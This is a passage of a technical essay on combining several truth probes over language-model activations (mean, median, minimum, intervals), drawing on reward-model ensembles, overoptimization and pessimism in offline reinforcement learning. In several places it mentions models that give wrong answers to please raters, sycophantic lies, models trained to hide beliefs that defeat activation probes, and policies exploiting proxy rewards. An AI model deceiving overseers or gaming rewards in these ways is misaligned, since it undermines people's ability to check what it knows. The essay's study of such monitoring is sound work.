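# Reporting the lowest of several truth probes: evidence from reward-model ensembles and offline reinforcement learning

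## Why there may be several truth probes, and the ways to combine them

A truth probe is a small classifier that scores how true a statement is from a language model's internal activations, which are the numbers the model computes at each layer as it processes text. Researchers build these probes because a model's answers are a poor guide to the information inside it. A model that has learned to imitate human text will repeat common misconceptions, and one that has learned to please human raters may give wrong answers that the raters cannot catch. If the activations still differ between true and false statements, a probe could detect the difference.

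Several probes can fit the same evidence and still disagree about a new statement. Someone who can't tell which probe tracks truth needs a rule for combining their scores into one. A cautious rule is to report the lowest score. Researchers have more experience with such rules in two other areas of machine learning: training language models against learned reward scores, and reinforcement learning from fixed datasets. How far those results apply to truth probes depends on why the probes differ and how people use the scores.

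### How a probe learns

With labels, the recipe is short. A researcher collects statements whose truth is beyond dispute, such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan", runs each through the model, and records the vector of activations x at one layer, usually over the last word or the closing full stop. A linear probe then computes

p(x) = σ(θ · x + b)

Here θ is a list of weights, one per activation. The product θ · x multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. b is a constant, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. θ can also be seen as a direction in the space of activations, and the score depends on how far the statement's activations lie along that direction.

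Logistic regression picks the θ and b that best predict the labels. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) also used a method that needs no fitting. They subtracted the average activation for false statements (μ⁻) from the average for true ones (μ⁺), so θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻. On the larger Llama 2 models, this direction classified statements about as well as logistic regression. In seven of eight conditions, shifting the activations along it also changed the model's true-or-false answers more than shifting them along the other methods' directions, which is some evidence that this direction helps produce those answers.

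Labels run out where probes would be most useful, on questions that people cannot answer themselves. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a method that uses none, contrast-consistent search (CCS). It relies on a logical property of truth: a statement and its negation cannot both be true. The method turns each yes-or-no question into a contrast pair, say "Are cats mammals? Yes" (x⁺) and "Are cats mammals? No" (x⁻), and records the activations for both. Within a pair the most obvious difference is the final word. To remove it, the method subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each of them, and does the same for the "No" texts. It then searches for the θ and b that make the sum of two terms, averaged over all pairs, as small as possible:

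consistency = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

confidence = min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The consistency term is zero when the two scores add up to 1, so a useless probe that returns 0.5 for everything would satisfy it. The confidence term penalizes that probe. It equals 0.25 for scores of 0.5 and 0.5, 0.16 for 0.6 and 0.4, and 0.0001 for 0.99 and 0.01. The confidence term also fails on its own, because a probe could minimize it by returning 0 for both halves of every pair. Training pushes the scores toward 0 or 1 even when the underlying information is uncertain, so a CCS score of 0.97 does not mean a 97% chance of truth.

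The two terms also don't determine which of the probe's answers means "true", because a perfectly consistent probe has the same loss as one that gives the opposite answer to every question. Burns and colleagues kept whichever orientation gave the higher accuracy. Averaged over ten datasets and five models, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly. Reading the answer off the model's own output probabilities, with a correction for bias toward one label, gave 67.2%, and logistic regression with labels gave 83.7%. The most encouraging result was that CCS did not lose accuracy on one model, UnifiedQA, when the researchers misled the model by putting a string of wrongly answered questions before the real one. The model's direct accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

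### Why more than one candidate survives

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that every yes-or-no feature of the questions can satisfy the conditions of CCS. The argument for CCS had been that few features other than truth would. If h is any property that equals 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, such as whether the question mentions an animal, a probe can return p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. The consistency term is then [h − (1 − (1 − h))]², which is 0. The confidence term is also 0, because either h or 1 − h is always 0. The probe therefore reaches the lowest possible loss even if h is unrelated to truth.

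The proof shows only that such probes exist. A linear probe may be unable to express h, and training may never find h. Farquhar and colleagues argue that the result of training depends on which feature is most prominent in the activations. They tested this on the task of judging the sentiment of film reviews. They added the word "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the end of the rest. On the language model Chinchilla, accuracy at judging sentiment fell to 50%, which is chance, while a substantial number of CCS probes sorted the prompts by their last word with 100% accuracy.

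No real dataset looks like that, as they concede. A later experiment of theirs comes closer. The task was to name the topic of a text, and the prompt introduced a character, Alice, who answers correctly except when the topic is a company, because she dislikes capitalism. The researchers trained CCS probes that differed only in their random starting weights. On texts about other topics the probes did fairly well. On texts about companies, almost half of them gave Alice's wrong answer and the others gave the right one. So the same data and the same loss produced probes that agree on most inputs and contradict each other on the rest, which is exactly the situation in which someone needs a combination rule. (Two simpler label-free methods mostly gave the right topic here, so the split is not inevitable.)

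Fabien Roger counted the candidates another way in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (2023). Roger trained a CCS probe, then a second with its direction at right angles to the first, then a third at right angles to both, and so on for 20 rounds. Accuracy fell only slightly, for example from 92% for the first probe to 91% for the second on UnifiedQA. Combinations of these directions often work too, so Roger estimated that singling out the right one takes at least 20 bits of information.

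A CCS co-author partly countered this in a reply to the post by asking whether the 20 probes sort statements into nearly the same true and false groups. If they do, they are equivalent for practical purposes, and it hardly matters how they are combined. Probes can classify statements the same way even when their directions are at right angles. Roger's data slightly support this possibility. Removing a single direction, the difference of means, reduced accuracy to chance, so the 20 probes seem to have drawn on parts of one signal.

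A few trusted labels can determine the sign of a probe, but they are of limited help in choosing the right candidate, because the statements that people label with confidence are mostly ones that people commonly believe. Truth and common belief coincide on such data, so adding more of it cannot separate them. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that, with simple, uncontroversial statements, they cannot distinguish truth from "commonly believed" or "verifiable".

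Training on more varied labels rules out some probes that fit the labels without tracking truth. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, true and false statements of the form "x is larger than y" separate along one direction, and statements of the form "x is smaller than y" separate along the opposite one. A probe that had learned only the first form would score the second backwards. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports the same reversal for negation. Probes trained on simple affirmative facts were near-perfect on those facts from layer 4 onward, yet in layers 4 to 10 they ranked nearly all false negated statements above the true ones. The reversal disappeared in the middle layers. Marks and Tegmark found that training on statements together with their opposites produces better probes. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports a similar result for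 lying. Probes transfer across most domains but fail on sycophantic lies, and training on all domains at once restores strong performance. This approach requires knowing which distinction matters and having labels on both sides of it.

A probe trained without labels tends to pick up the most salient feature, which may not be truth. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that once normalization has removed the difference between "Yes" and "No", the next most salient feature may not be knowledge. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a newer label-free method that did no better than guessing when the target concept was an arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested label-free probes and probes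 trained on easy labelled comparisons of numbers. Both did significantly worse on the harder datasets the team built, some of which contained features more salient than truth, such as the political leaning of a claim.

The problem persists in larger models. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested lie detectors on 31 models of up to a trillion parameters. When a prompt induced the lying, the detectors worked better on more capable models. But the activation probes' performance dropped sharply on 13 models trained to have hidden beliefs.

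Defenders of label-free probing can argue that there are few truth-like features, so one could list them all and then identify the right one. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this, because features that represent what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe help a model predict internet text, and each such set of beliefs can be as consistent under negation as the truth. The disagreement matters for any combination rule, because all of them rest on the hope, which Canavan and colleagues state openly, that at least one predictor in the set is correct.

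### Five rules for turning many scores into one

The N surviving probes give a statement the scores s₁ to s_N, with mean m and variance v (the average squared distance from m). The standard deviation is the square root of v. The table applies five rules to two invented statements. The probes score statement A at 0.95, 0.90, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.20, and statement B at 0.75, 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.65.

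| Rule | Formula | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | m = (s₁ + … + s_N) / N | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Median | the middle score in order of size | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Minimum | the lowest score | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| Mean minus c standard deviations (c = 1) | m − c√v | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| Mean minus λ times the variance (λ = 0.5) | m − λv | 0.72 | 0.70 |

The mean and the median put A ahead, while the minimum and the standard-deviation penalty put B ahead. The variance penalty can put either one ahead, depending on λ. With λ = 1, A drops to 0.68 and falls behind B. We can't tell from the scores alone which order is right. The minimum is right about A if the probe that returned 0.20 is the only one that tracks truth, and the median is right if that probe is broken. CCS probes tend to give scores near 0 or 1, so their mean is roughly the share of probes that score the statement as true, their median is a majority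 vote, and their minimum is high only if every probe scores the statement as true.

The names and formulas for these combinations come mostly from work on reward models. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar et al., 2023) compares the mean, the minimum (which it calls worst-case optimization) and the variance penalty. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal et al., 2023) uses the mean, the median, the minimum and the mean minus one standard deviation.

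The two penalties behave differently because variance is in squared units. Multiplying every score by ten multiplies the standard deviation by ten but the variance by a hundred, so a λ chosen for the variance penalty on one scale does not carry over to another. On scores between 0 and 1, the variance cannot exceed 0.25, so a variance penalty with λ = 0.5 never subtracts more than 0.125, however much the probes disagree.

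The minimum is itself close to a standard-deviation penalty under some conditions. An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, use a standard approximation for N scores drawn from a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s:

expected minimum ≈ m − Φ⁻¹[(N − π/8) / (N − π/4 + 1)] × s

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function. The multiplier is about 1.2 for five scores, 1.6 for ten and 3.0 for five hundred, so the minimum becomes harsher as the ensemble grows, even if nobody intended that. The approximation also depends heavily on the scores being normally distributed. For statement A, it predicts a minimum near 0.42, but the actual minimum is 0.20 because one probe's score is far from the other four.

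Taking the median or the minimum also requires the scores to be on a common scale. Reward models learn from comparisons between two responses to the same prompt, so adding a constant to both scores doesn't affect training. If each model in the ensemble ends up with a different constant, the lowest score may only show which model has the lowest constant. Eisenstein and colleagues call such order statistics meaningless, and they added a term to the training loss that pulls the scores toward zero. Truth probes have a similar problem, because a single CCS probe with the wrong sign would give true statements low scores, and the minimum would report those scores. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) objects to ensembles because each extra reward model takes memory and computing time. This is less of a concern for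 truth probes, since an extra linear probe adds only one vector.

The system can also abstain, returning no score when the probes differ by more than some threshold. All five rules always return a number, and a reader who sees only 0.20 cannot tell whether every probe scored the statement low or just one did.

### Where people have tried these rules

A reward model is a network that learns from human comparisons to predict which of two responses people would prefer. Developers then use its score in place of human judgement. The simplest way to do this is best-of-n, which means sampling n responses from the language model and keeping the one with the highest score. Developers can also use reinforcement learning, which adjusts the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely.

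Either way, the outputs move away from what the original model would have produced. Researchers measure this distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new distribution of responses and the old. For best-of-n, the usual formula is log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives about 1.8 for n = 16 and about 10 for n = 60,000. In reinforcement learning, developers often add a KL penalty, which subtracts a multiple of log(π/π₀) from each reward. Here π is the probability that the current model gives the response, and π₀ is the probability that the starting model gave it.

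Distance matters because the reward model is only a proxy. Past some point its score keeps rising while real quality stalls or falls, which is called overoptimization. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this without human raters. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the humans and labelled pairs of responses. They trained proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels, then optimized against the proxies while tracking the gold score, which rose and then fell. For best-of-n, the gold score fitted the curve d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β depend on the proxy. The curve peaks at d = α/2β, and choosing from more responses beyond that point makes the chosen ones worse. In their setup, the KL penalty worked much like stopping early, because it limited how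 far the model moved but did not raise the gold score at a given distance.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) also accounts for the amount of training data. In that paper, performance grows roughly with the square root of the smaller of the KL budget and the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Once the data become the limit, a larger KL budget improves performance little.

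Researchers use ensembles because reward models, like truth probes, can perform alike on familiar data but give different results elsewhere. For each task and model size, Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models with nearly the same accuracy on held-out comparisons. When used to pick the best of 16 responses, two models from different pretraining runs chose different responses more than half the time on both of the tasks for which the researchers report the figure.

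Offline reinforcement learning meets a related difficulty without any language model. In reinforcement learning generally, an agent learns a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, that collects as much reward as possible over time. An online agent acts, observes the result and learns from it. An offline agent has only a fixed record of earlier actions, an approach that Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, recommend for settings such as health care and driving, where trial and error is dangerous. Many methods learn a Q-function, Q(s, a), which estimates the total future reward from taking action a in state s. Q-learning adjusts the estimates until they satisfy

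Q(s, a) = r + γ × (expected value of the largest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′)

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, and γ is a discount factor of at most 1.

The overestimates come from taking the largest value. Suppose three actions in state s′ are each worth 5, and the estimates are 4, 5 and 7. The equation uses 7, so it favours upward errors, and the inflated value then feeds into the estimates for earlier states. An online agent would eventually try the action estimated at 7, receive 5 and correct the estimate. An agent limited to a fixed dataset cannot do this, and its estimates are least reliable for actions that the dataset does not contain. An and colleagues respond by training many Q-functions and using the lowest value. They interpret this as a lower confidence bound, an estimate reduced in proportion to its uncertainty.

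Both fields study scores that a search optimizes. Best-of-n picks the response with the highest reward and Q-learning picks the action with the highest value, so each tends to pick one whose estimate is too high. A person who runs a few probes on a single statement and reads the result has not searched for a high score, and the probes' errors on that statement need not be overestimates. Results about optimized scores may therefore not carry over to scores that someone only reads and reports.

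## What the lowest probe score guarantees, and on what conditions

Suppose someone only reads the reported score, and accepts a statement as true when that score is at least t, say 0.8. If one of the probes tracks truth, the minimum rule never gives more false assurance (acceptance of false statements) than that probe would give alone, even though nobody knows which probe it is. This follows from arithmetic alone, because the lowest score is never higher than that probe's score.

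### The proof and the price

Call the truth-tracking probe's score s*. It is one of the scores s₁ to s_N.

1. The lowest of several numbers cannot exceed any of them, so min(s₁, …, s_N) ≤ s*.
2. If the minimum is at least t, so is s*. Every false statement that the minimum rule accepts is therefore one that the truth-tracking probe accepts too.

The proof makes no assumption about probabilities. The probes' errors can be correlated, and the new statements can differ from the training data in any way. The proof also doesn't use the fact that s* tracks truth, so the same two-line argument applies to every probe in the ensemble. On any collection of statements, the minimum rule therefore accepts no more false statements than the probe that accepts the fewest false ones, and including a truth-tracking probe keeps that number small.

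The minimum rule can reject true statements, because a single probe score below t is enough for rejection. Adding a probe can reduce the number of accepted statements, true or false, but can never increase it. In the extreme case, adding a probe that scores every statement 0 would satisfy the guarantee and eliminate false assurance, but only because the ensemble would reject everything.

The comparison also holds only when the minimum and the truth-tracking probe use the same threshold. If the minimum rejects too many true statements, a user may lower t from 0.8 to 0.6. The minimum then accepts no more false statements than the truth-tracking probe does at 0.6, but that may be many more than the probe accepted at 0.8.

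### Three probes and a thousand statements

In an invented example, three probes judge 500 true and 500 false statements. Probe A accepts 90% of the true statements and 5% of the false ones. Probe B accepts 80% of the true statements and 20% of the false ones. Probe C accepts 50% of both, which is no better than chance. The first case assumes that the probes' errors are independent given the label, so among true statements, knowing one probe's verdict doesn't help predict another's, and the same holds among false statements. The chance that all three accept is then 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36 for a true statement and 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.005 for a false one. The chance that a majority accepts is the sum of the chances that each pair accepts, minus twice the chance that all three do. This is 0.85 for a true statement and 0.125 for a false one.

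| Rule | True accepted | False accepted | False share of accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 450 | 25 | 5.3% |
| B alone | 400 | 100 | 20% |
| C alone | 250 | 250 | 50% |
| Majority, independent errors | 425 | 62.5 | 12.8% |
| Unanimity, independent errors | 180 | 2.5 | 1.4% |
| Unanimity, B and C accept all of A's 25 | 180 | 25 | 12.2% |

The majority vote does worse than A on both counts, because B and C can outvote A. Unanimity cuts false assurance to a tenth of A's but rejects 270 of the true statements that A accepts. Much of that loss comes from C, which is a useless probe. Requiring only A and B to agree would accept 360 true statements and 5 false ones.

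Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how bad it is to accept a false statement compared with missing a true one. Suppose accepting one false statement is as bad as missing k truths. Using A alone is then as bad as missing 50 + 25k truths, and requiring unanimity is as bad as missing 320 + 2.5k, so unanimity is better only if k is above 12. Someone who can't identify A might instead pick one of the three probes at random, which would miss 133 truths and accept 125 false statements on average. Unanimity is better than that if k is above about 1.5.

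The last row of the table drops the assumption of independence for the false statements. If B and C accept every false statement that A accepts, unanimity accepts all 25 of them. That is 5% of the false statements, exactly the guaranteed limit. The rule still loses the 270 truths, so the accepted statements are now less reliable than A's: 12.2% of them are false instead of 5.3%. The proof limits how many false statements are accepted, not their share of the accepted statements. The benefit of unanimity over A therefore depends on how far the probes' errors coincide. It also depends on how the statements were chosen, since a search for high scores can find statements on which every probe errs.

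### Unanimity with the option to abstain

*Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings* (Khani, Rinard and Liang, 2016) applies the same idea in a working system that translates questions such as "area of Ohio" into database queries. The training examples pair whole questions with whole queries and don't show which word corresponds to which part of the query, so several word-by-word mappings can fit. The system considers every mapping that fits all the examples. If they all give the same output for a new question, it returns that output, and otherwise it returns "don't know".

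If the family of mappings includes the true one and the examples contain no errors, the true mapping is among those that fit the examples. When they all give the same output, it is also the true mapping's output, so every answer the system gives is correct. Khani and colleagues also show that no other rule with the same guarantee can answer more often, a result that the argument for probes lacks. When the system abstains, at least two outputs remain possible, and choosing any of them would be a guess.

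On GeoQuery, a standard set of 880 questions about US geography, the system made no errors. It recovered the right query components for 70% of the test questions and the complete query for 59%. The best system at the time reached 91.1% on both precision and recall. The researchers admit that their modelling assumptions are wrong for real data, yet precision was still perfect, so the conditions are sufficient but not strictly necessary. They also showed how to allow for a given number of mistakes in the training outputs, but more mappings then fit and fewer questions get a unanimous answer.

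Their guarantee covers every mapping that fits, but an ensemble contains only a few of the probes that fit. Including every probe that fits would not help. In the linear version of their method, the system can answer a new input only if it is a linear combination of training inputs. For example, the system can work out "area of Ohio" as "cities in Ohio" minus "cities in Iowa" plus "area of Iowa".

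Linear probes have the same limitation. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model has 4,096 activations per layer, so 1,000 labelled statements leave θ unconstrained in at least 3,096 dimensions. Changing θ in those dimensions doesn't affect any training score, but it can make a new statement's score arbitrarily high or low unless that statement's activations are a linear combination of the training ones. The lowest score over all the linear probes that fit would therefore be close to 0 for almost every new statement. A usable ensemble can include only some of the probes that fit, and its guarantee is only as good as the best probe it includes.

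### Whether the ensemble contains a truth-tracking probe

Eisenstein and colleagues built reward-model ensembles whose members, for a given task, learn from the same data and differ only in their random seeds. The members all estimate the same quantity, with different errors. Candidate truth features, however, may track different things, such as truth, common belief, and what a character in the prompt believes. In that case, the lowest score indicates whether a statement meets all of these criteria.

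Developers sometimes want responses that are good in every respect. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, wanted responses that were both helpful and harmless, and had a reward for each. They converted each reward into the log-probability that the response beats a reference response, and added the results. Adding logarithms multiplies the probabilities, which gives the probability that the response is good on both counts if the two judgements are independent for a given prompt and response. In their example, one response has probabilities of 0.9 and 0.9, and another has 0.45 and 0.99. The products are 0.81 and about 0.45, so the first response ranks higher, while adding the untransformed rewards gives the two the same score. Taking the minimum also ranks the first response higher, at 0.9 against 0.45.

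For truth probes, a high score from every candidate is the wrong target. If one candidate tracks truth and another tracks common belief, the minimum rule accepts only statements that are both true and widely believed. This keeps out popular falsehoods, but it also gives low scores to truths that few people believe, and a main reason for reading a model's activations was to find out about matters that people can't judge. The true statements that score low are therefore the most informative ones, whereas in the example with A, B and C they were a random selection.

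There may also be no single probe that tracks truth on every task. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that the directions of probes trained on different tasks mostly have cosine similarities below 0.5, and that a probe works on another task only when the two directions are similar. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, probes could classify simple facts from earlier layers than arithmetic and counting statements. A probe that tracks truth about geography may therefore fail on arithmetic.

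A modified form of the guarantee still holds in this case. A false statement passes only if every probe accepts it, so one probe can catch false geography and another false arithmetic. But true statements also need every probe to accept them, so a geography probe that gives low scores to sums will make the ensemble reject true sums, however good the arithmetic probe is.

If no probe tracks truth, the proof still holds but has little value. For example, if every probe tracks common belief, a popular falsehood gets a high minimum score, and the probes' agreement on it looks the same as agreement on a truth.

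Two lines of theoretical work assign a probability to the right candidate being in the set, instead of assuming that it is. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) imagine a committee of wise people judging how likely an action is to cause harm. Their theories all fit the data, and one unknown member has the correct theory. That member can be outvoted, but the highest probability of harm that any member gives is at least as high as the correct member's. The same argument supports taking the minimum when the scores measure safety, because a high probability of harm is a low probability of safety.

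Real theories are not equally plausible, so Bengio and colleagues weight each one by its posterior, which is its prior plausibility multiplied by how well it predicted the data, rescaled so the weights add up to 1. They rank the theories by weight and keep a theory in the cautious set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every theory ranked above it. They prove that if α is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ the highest harm estimate in the set is never below the true probability of harm. This can require a very inclusive set. With 1,024 theories of equal prior plausibility and δ = 0.05, α has to be below about 0.00005.

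In the paper's experiment, an agent chose among ten actions whose rewards followed one of 1,024 possible rules. Any reward above a limit counted as an explosion and ended the episode. A guardrail blocked actions whose estimated probability of explosion was too high. Over 10,000 episodes, a small α blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions but little reward. With α near 1, the guardrail rarely blocked anything, and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed much like a guardrail that averaged the harm estimates using the posterior weights, so the experiment gives no clear reason to prefer the cautious rule to a weighted mean. The paper lists overcaution as an open problem, because simple theories can fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions.

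A better argument for caution is in a different passage of the paper. Under one theory, a variable records whether harm occurred, and under another, it records whether someone *registered* harm. The two theories predict the same data as long as the recording works, so no amount of that data shifts their relative weight. Likewise, statements that people label correctly can't distinguish truth from common belief. A method that picks the best-supported theory may therefore pick the wrong one. If α is small enough, the cautious set very probably contains both theories, and taking the highest harm estimate doesn't require choosing between them.

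Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, apply the idea to an agent that acts over time. Their agent takes the most probable models of the world until these cover a share β of its posterior, then chooses the policy whose worst expected reward across those models is highest. Cohen and Hutter assume that the true model is among the candidates. They prove that, for any event that has never happened and is within a certain complexity class, the agent's chance of ever being the first to cause it is at most (1 − β)/w, where w is the prior weight of a model that matches the true world until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. If w is 0.001 and β is 0.9999, the chance is at most 10%. The guarantee therefore requires the candidates to include this pessimistic model as well as the true one.

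The agent avoids paralysis because it has a mentor, who may be a human. It hands the decision to the mentor when its own worst-case value is zero or when the mentor seems likely to do better. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of handing over falls toward zero. They concede that the agent is computable in practice only for very simple sets of models, and they cite an earlier finding by Gaskett that extreme pessimism did more harm than good. The minimum rule for probes includes no mentor, so someone would have to send the low-scoring statements to a person for checking.

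Neither proof transfers directly to truth probes. Both need a prior and a measure of how well each candidate predicts the data, but the label-free loss of contrast-consistent search does not favor truth over other consistent features.

### Whether the scores share a scale

Reward models are the clearest example of how a minimum can be meaningless. Developers usually train them with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer response y₂ to response y₁ for a prompt x is σ(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁)). As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, this makes training a logistic regression on reward differences. A constant C(x) added to both rewards cancels, so training doesn't determine it, and it can differ between prompts and between models.

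Suppose model P gives two responses rewards of 1.0 and 0.0, and model Q gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The minimums are 0.2 and 0.0, so the first response wins. If we add 5 to both of P's rewards, which doesn't change how well P fits the data, they become 6.0 and 5.0. Both minimums then come from Q, at 0.2 and 0.8, so the second response wins. The mean avoids this problem when ranking responses to one prompt. In this example, the first response's mean is 0.2 higher both before and after the change.

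Eisenstein and colleagues add a term to the training loss proportional to [r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻)]², where y⁺ is the preferred response and y⁻ the other one. This makes the two rewards in each pair sum to roughly zero. In the example, P's rewards become 0.5 and −0.5 and Q's become −0.3 and 0.3, so the first response has the higher minimum whatever constants the models started with. Wang and colleagues instead subtract the reward of a reference response. For harmlessness they use variations of "I can't answer that", and for helpfulness they estimate the 85th percentile of the rewards of 64 sampled responses.

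Eisenstein and colleagues note that models trained on labels for individual examples, such as whether a summary is factual, don't need this correction. A truth probe trained by logistic regression on true and false statements is one of these models, because the labels determine its constant b. But they determine b only for the kind of statement in the training data, and three things can still go wrong.

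A probe may separate true from false statements on a new topic and still score them all too low. Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, found a similar problem with a probe for whether a passage contains the answer to a question. Their direction, a difference of average activations, consistently separated answerable from unanswerable questions across four datasets, but the best threshold varied. Resetting the threshold for each dataset, without changing the direction, improved performance on unfamiliar datasets. In an ensemble of truth probes, a probe whose offset was too low for a new topic would give the lowest score to nearly every statement on it.

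A probe can distinguish true statements from false ones but give the false ones higher scores. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that Marks and Tegmark's published probes, when trained on "larger than" statements and tested on "smaller than" ones, were 7% accurate for the 13-billion-parameter model and 55% accurate for the 70-billion-parameter one. With its sign reversed, the 13-billion-parameter model's probe would have been right 93% of the time. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, a probe trained on lies told to a listener who expects them ranked a true statement above a false one only about 28% of the time on other types of truth. If an ensemble contains a probe and its exact opposite, with scores s and 1 − s, the lowest score can never exceed 0.5.

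The danger of a reversed sign seems smaller in more capable models. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on negated ones, counting anything better than chance as a success. The probes failed on all six topics with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and succeeded on all six with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model tuned to follow instructions. But a probe that is only slightly better than chance would still cause many needless rejections.

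Two probes can agree on sign and offset but differ in calibration. Of the statements scored 0.9, nine in ten may be true for one probe and only six in ten for the other. Contrast-consistent search makes this mismatch likely because it pushes scores toward 0 and 1.

The two-line proof still holds despite these problems, because it applies to any list of numbers and any fixed threshold, but the problems can make it useless in practice. If the truth-tracking probe scores everything too high, passing its threshold is only weak evidence that a statement is true. The proof also doesn't cover rankings. For example, if the truth-tracking probe gives a true statement 0.8 and a false one 0.6, and a second probe gives them 0.3 and 0.5, the minimums are 0.3 and 0.5, so the false statement ranks higher.

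A few labels are enough to determine a probe's sign. Burns and colleagues propose a way to determine it without labels, using conjunctions, because "X and Y" cannot be true more often than X alone. To correct the offset, a researcher can subtract the average activation on the new topic, much as Burns and colleagues did separately for the "Yes" and "No" texts. This works only if the share of true statements is about the same as in the training data. If nearly all statements on the new topic are true, subtracting the average moves some of them to the false side.

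Calibration takes more labels. Platt scaling fits a new logistic curve, σ(as + c), that converts a probe's raw score s into an estimated probability, and Bao and colleagues used it for probes that don't produce probabilities themselves. Another option is to leave the scores unconverted and give each probe its own threshold. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) did this when reproducing an earlier deception probe, using 1,000 ordinary samples to set the threshold for a given false-alarm rate. For truth probes, the control samples would be statements known to be false, and each threshold would let through, say, 1% of them. Requiring every probe to accept a statement would then let through at most 1% of the controls, even if none of the probes tracks truth. Whether the same limit holds on a new topic depends on how closely its false statements resemble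 the controls, and nobody can check this on topics where statements can't be labeled.

### Whether a low score is the cautious one

Whether the lowest probe score is cautious depends on how the statement is worded. Suppose three probes score "The plant is safe" at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4. The minimum is 0.4, which is suitably cautious for someone deciding whether to run the plant. If each probe's scores for a statement and its negation sum to 1, the scores for "The plant is not safe" are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and the minimum is 0.1. Anyone who reads only that number will conclude that danger is unlikely, although one probe puts it at 0.6.

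The reason is that the lowest value of 1 − s belongs to the probe with the highest s:

min(1 − s₁, …, 1 − s_N) = 1 − max(s₁, …, s_N)

The mean doesn't have this problem. It gives 0.67 for safe and 0.33 for not safe, which add up to 1, while the two minimums add up to 0.5. Making each probe more consistent doesn't fix the minimum. Burns and colleagues answer each question with the average of p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), so a single probe's answers to a question and its negation add up to 1. The minimum over several such probes is still biased towards "no" on both.

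In the theoretical work, the cautious direction is known in advance. Bengio and colleagues define a harm variable and take its highest estimate, and Cohen and Hutter's agent uses the lowest estimate of reward. But a truth probe can be given any statement, and whether it is worse to wrongly believe or wrongly doubt that statement depends on what the reader will do with the answer. Wrongly believing "This patient has no allergy to penicillin" is more dangerous than wrongly doubting it, while the reverse is true of "This patient is allergic to penicillin".

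Reporting both the lowest and the highest score fixes this. "The plant is safe" gets 0.4 to 0.9, and its negation gets 0.1 to 0.6. The two intervals carry the same information, so it no longer matters which statement is scored. An operator can require that the lowest score for safety be high or, equivalently, that the highest score for danger be low. Philosophers who represent a person's beliefs by a set of probability functions also use the lowest and highest values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* describes such a set as a "credal committee" and calls the two ends the lower and upper envelopes.

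The guarantee extends to both ends of the interval, because the truth-tracking probe's score must lie between the lowest and highest scores. Unlike a confidence interval, this interval comes with no probability of containing the right answer, and adding probes can never narrow it. If one broken probe always returned 0 and another always returned 1, every interval would run from 0 to 1.

An interval also distinguishes unanimous rejection from disagreement. With probes A, B and C and independent errors, the minimum rule rejects 817.5 of the 1,000 statements. All three probes reject only 195 of these, 190 false and 5 true. The probes disagree on the other 622.5, slightly more than half of which are true.

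## The case for pessimism from reward-model ensembles

The case for pessimism is that when best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning optimizes the lowest score in an ensemble of reward models, it can exploit a mistake only if every model makes it.

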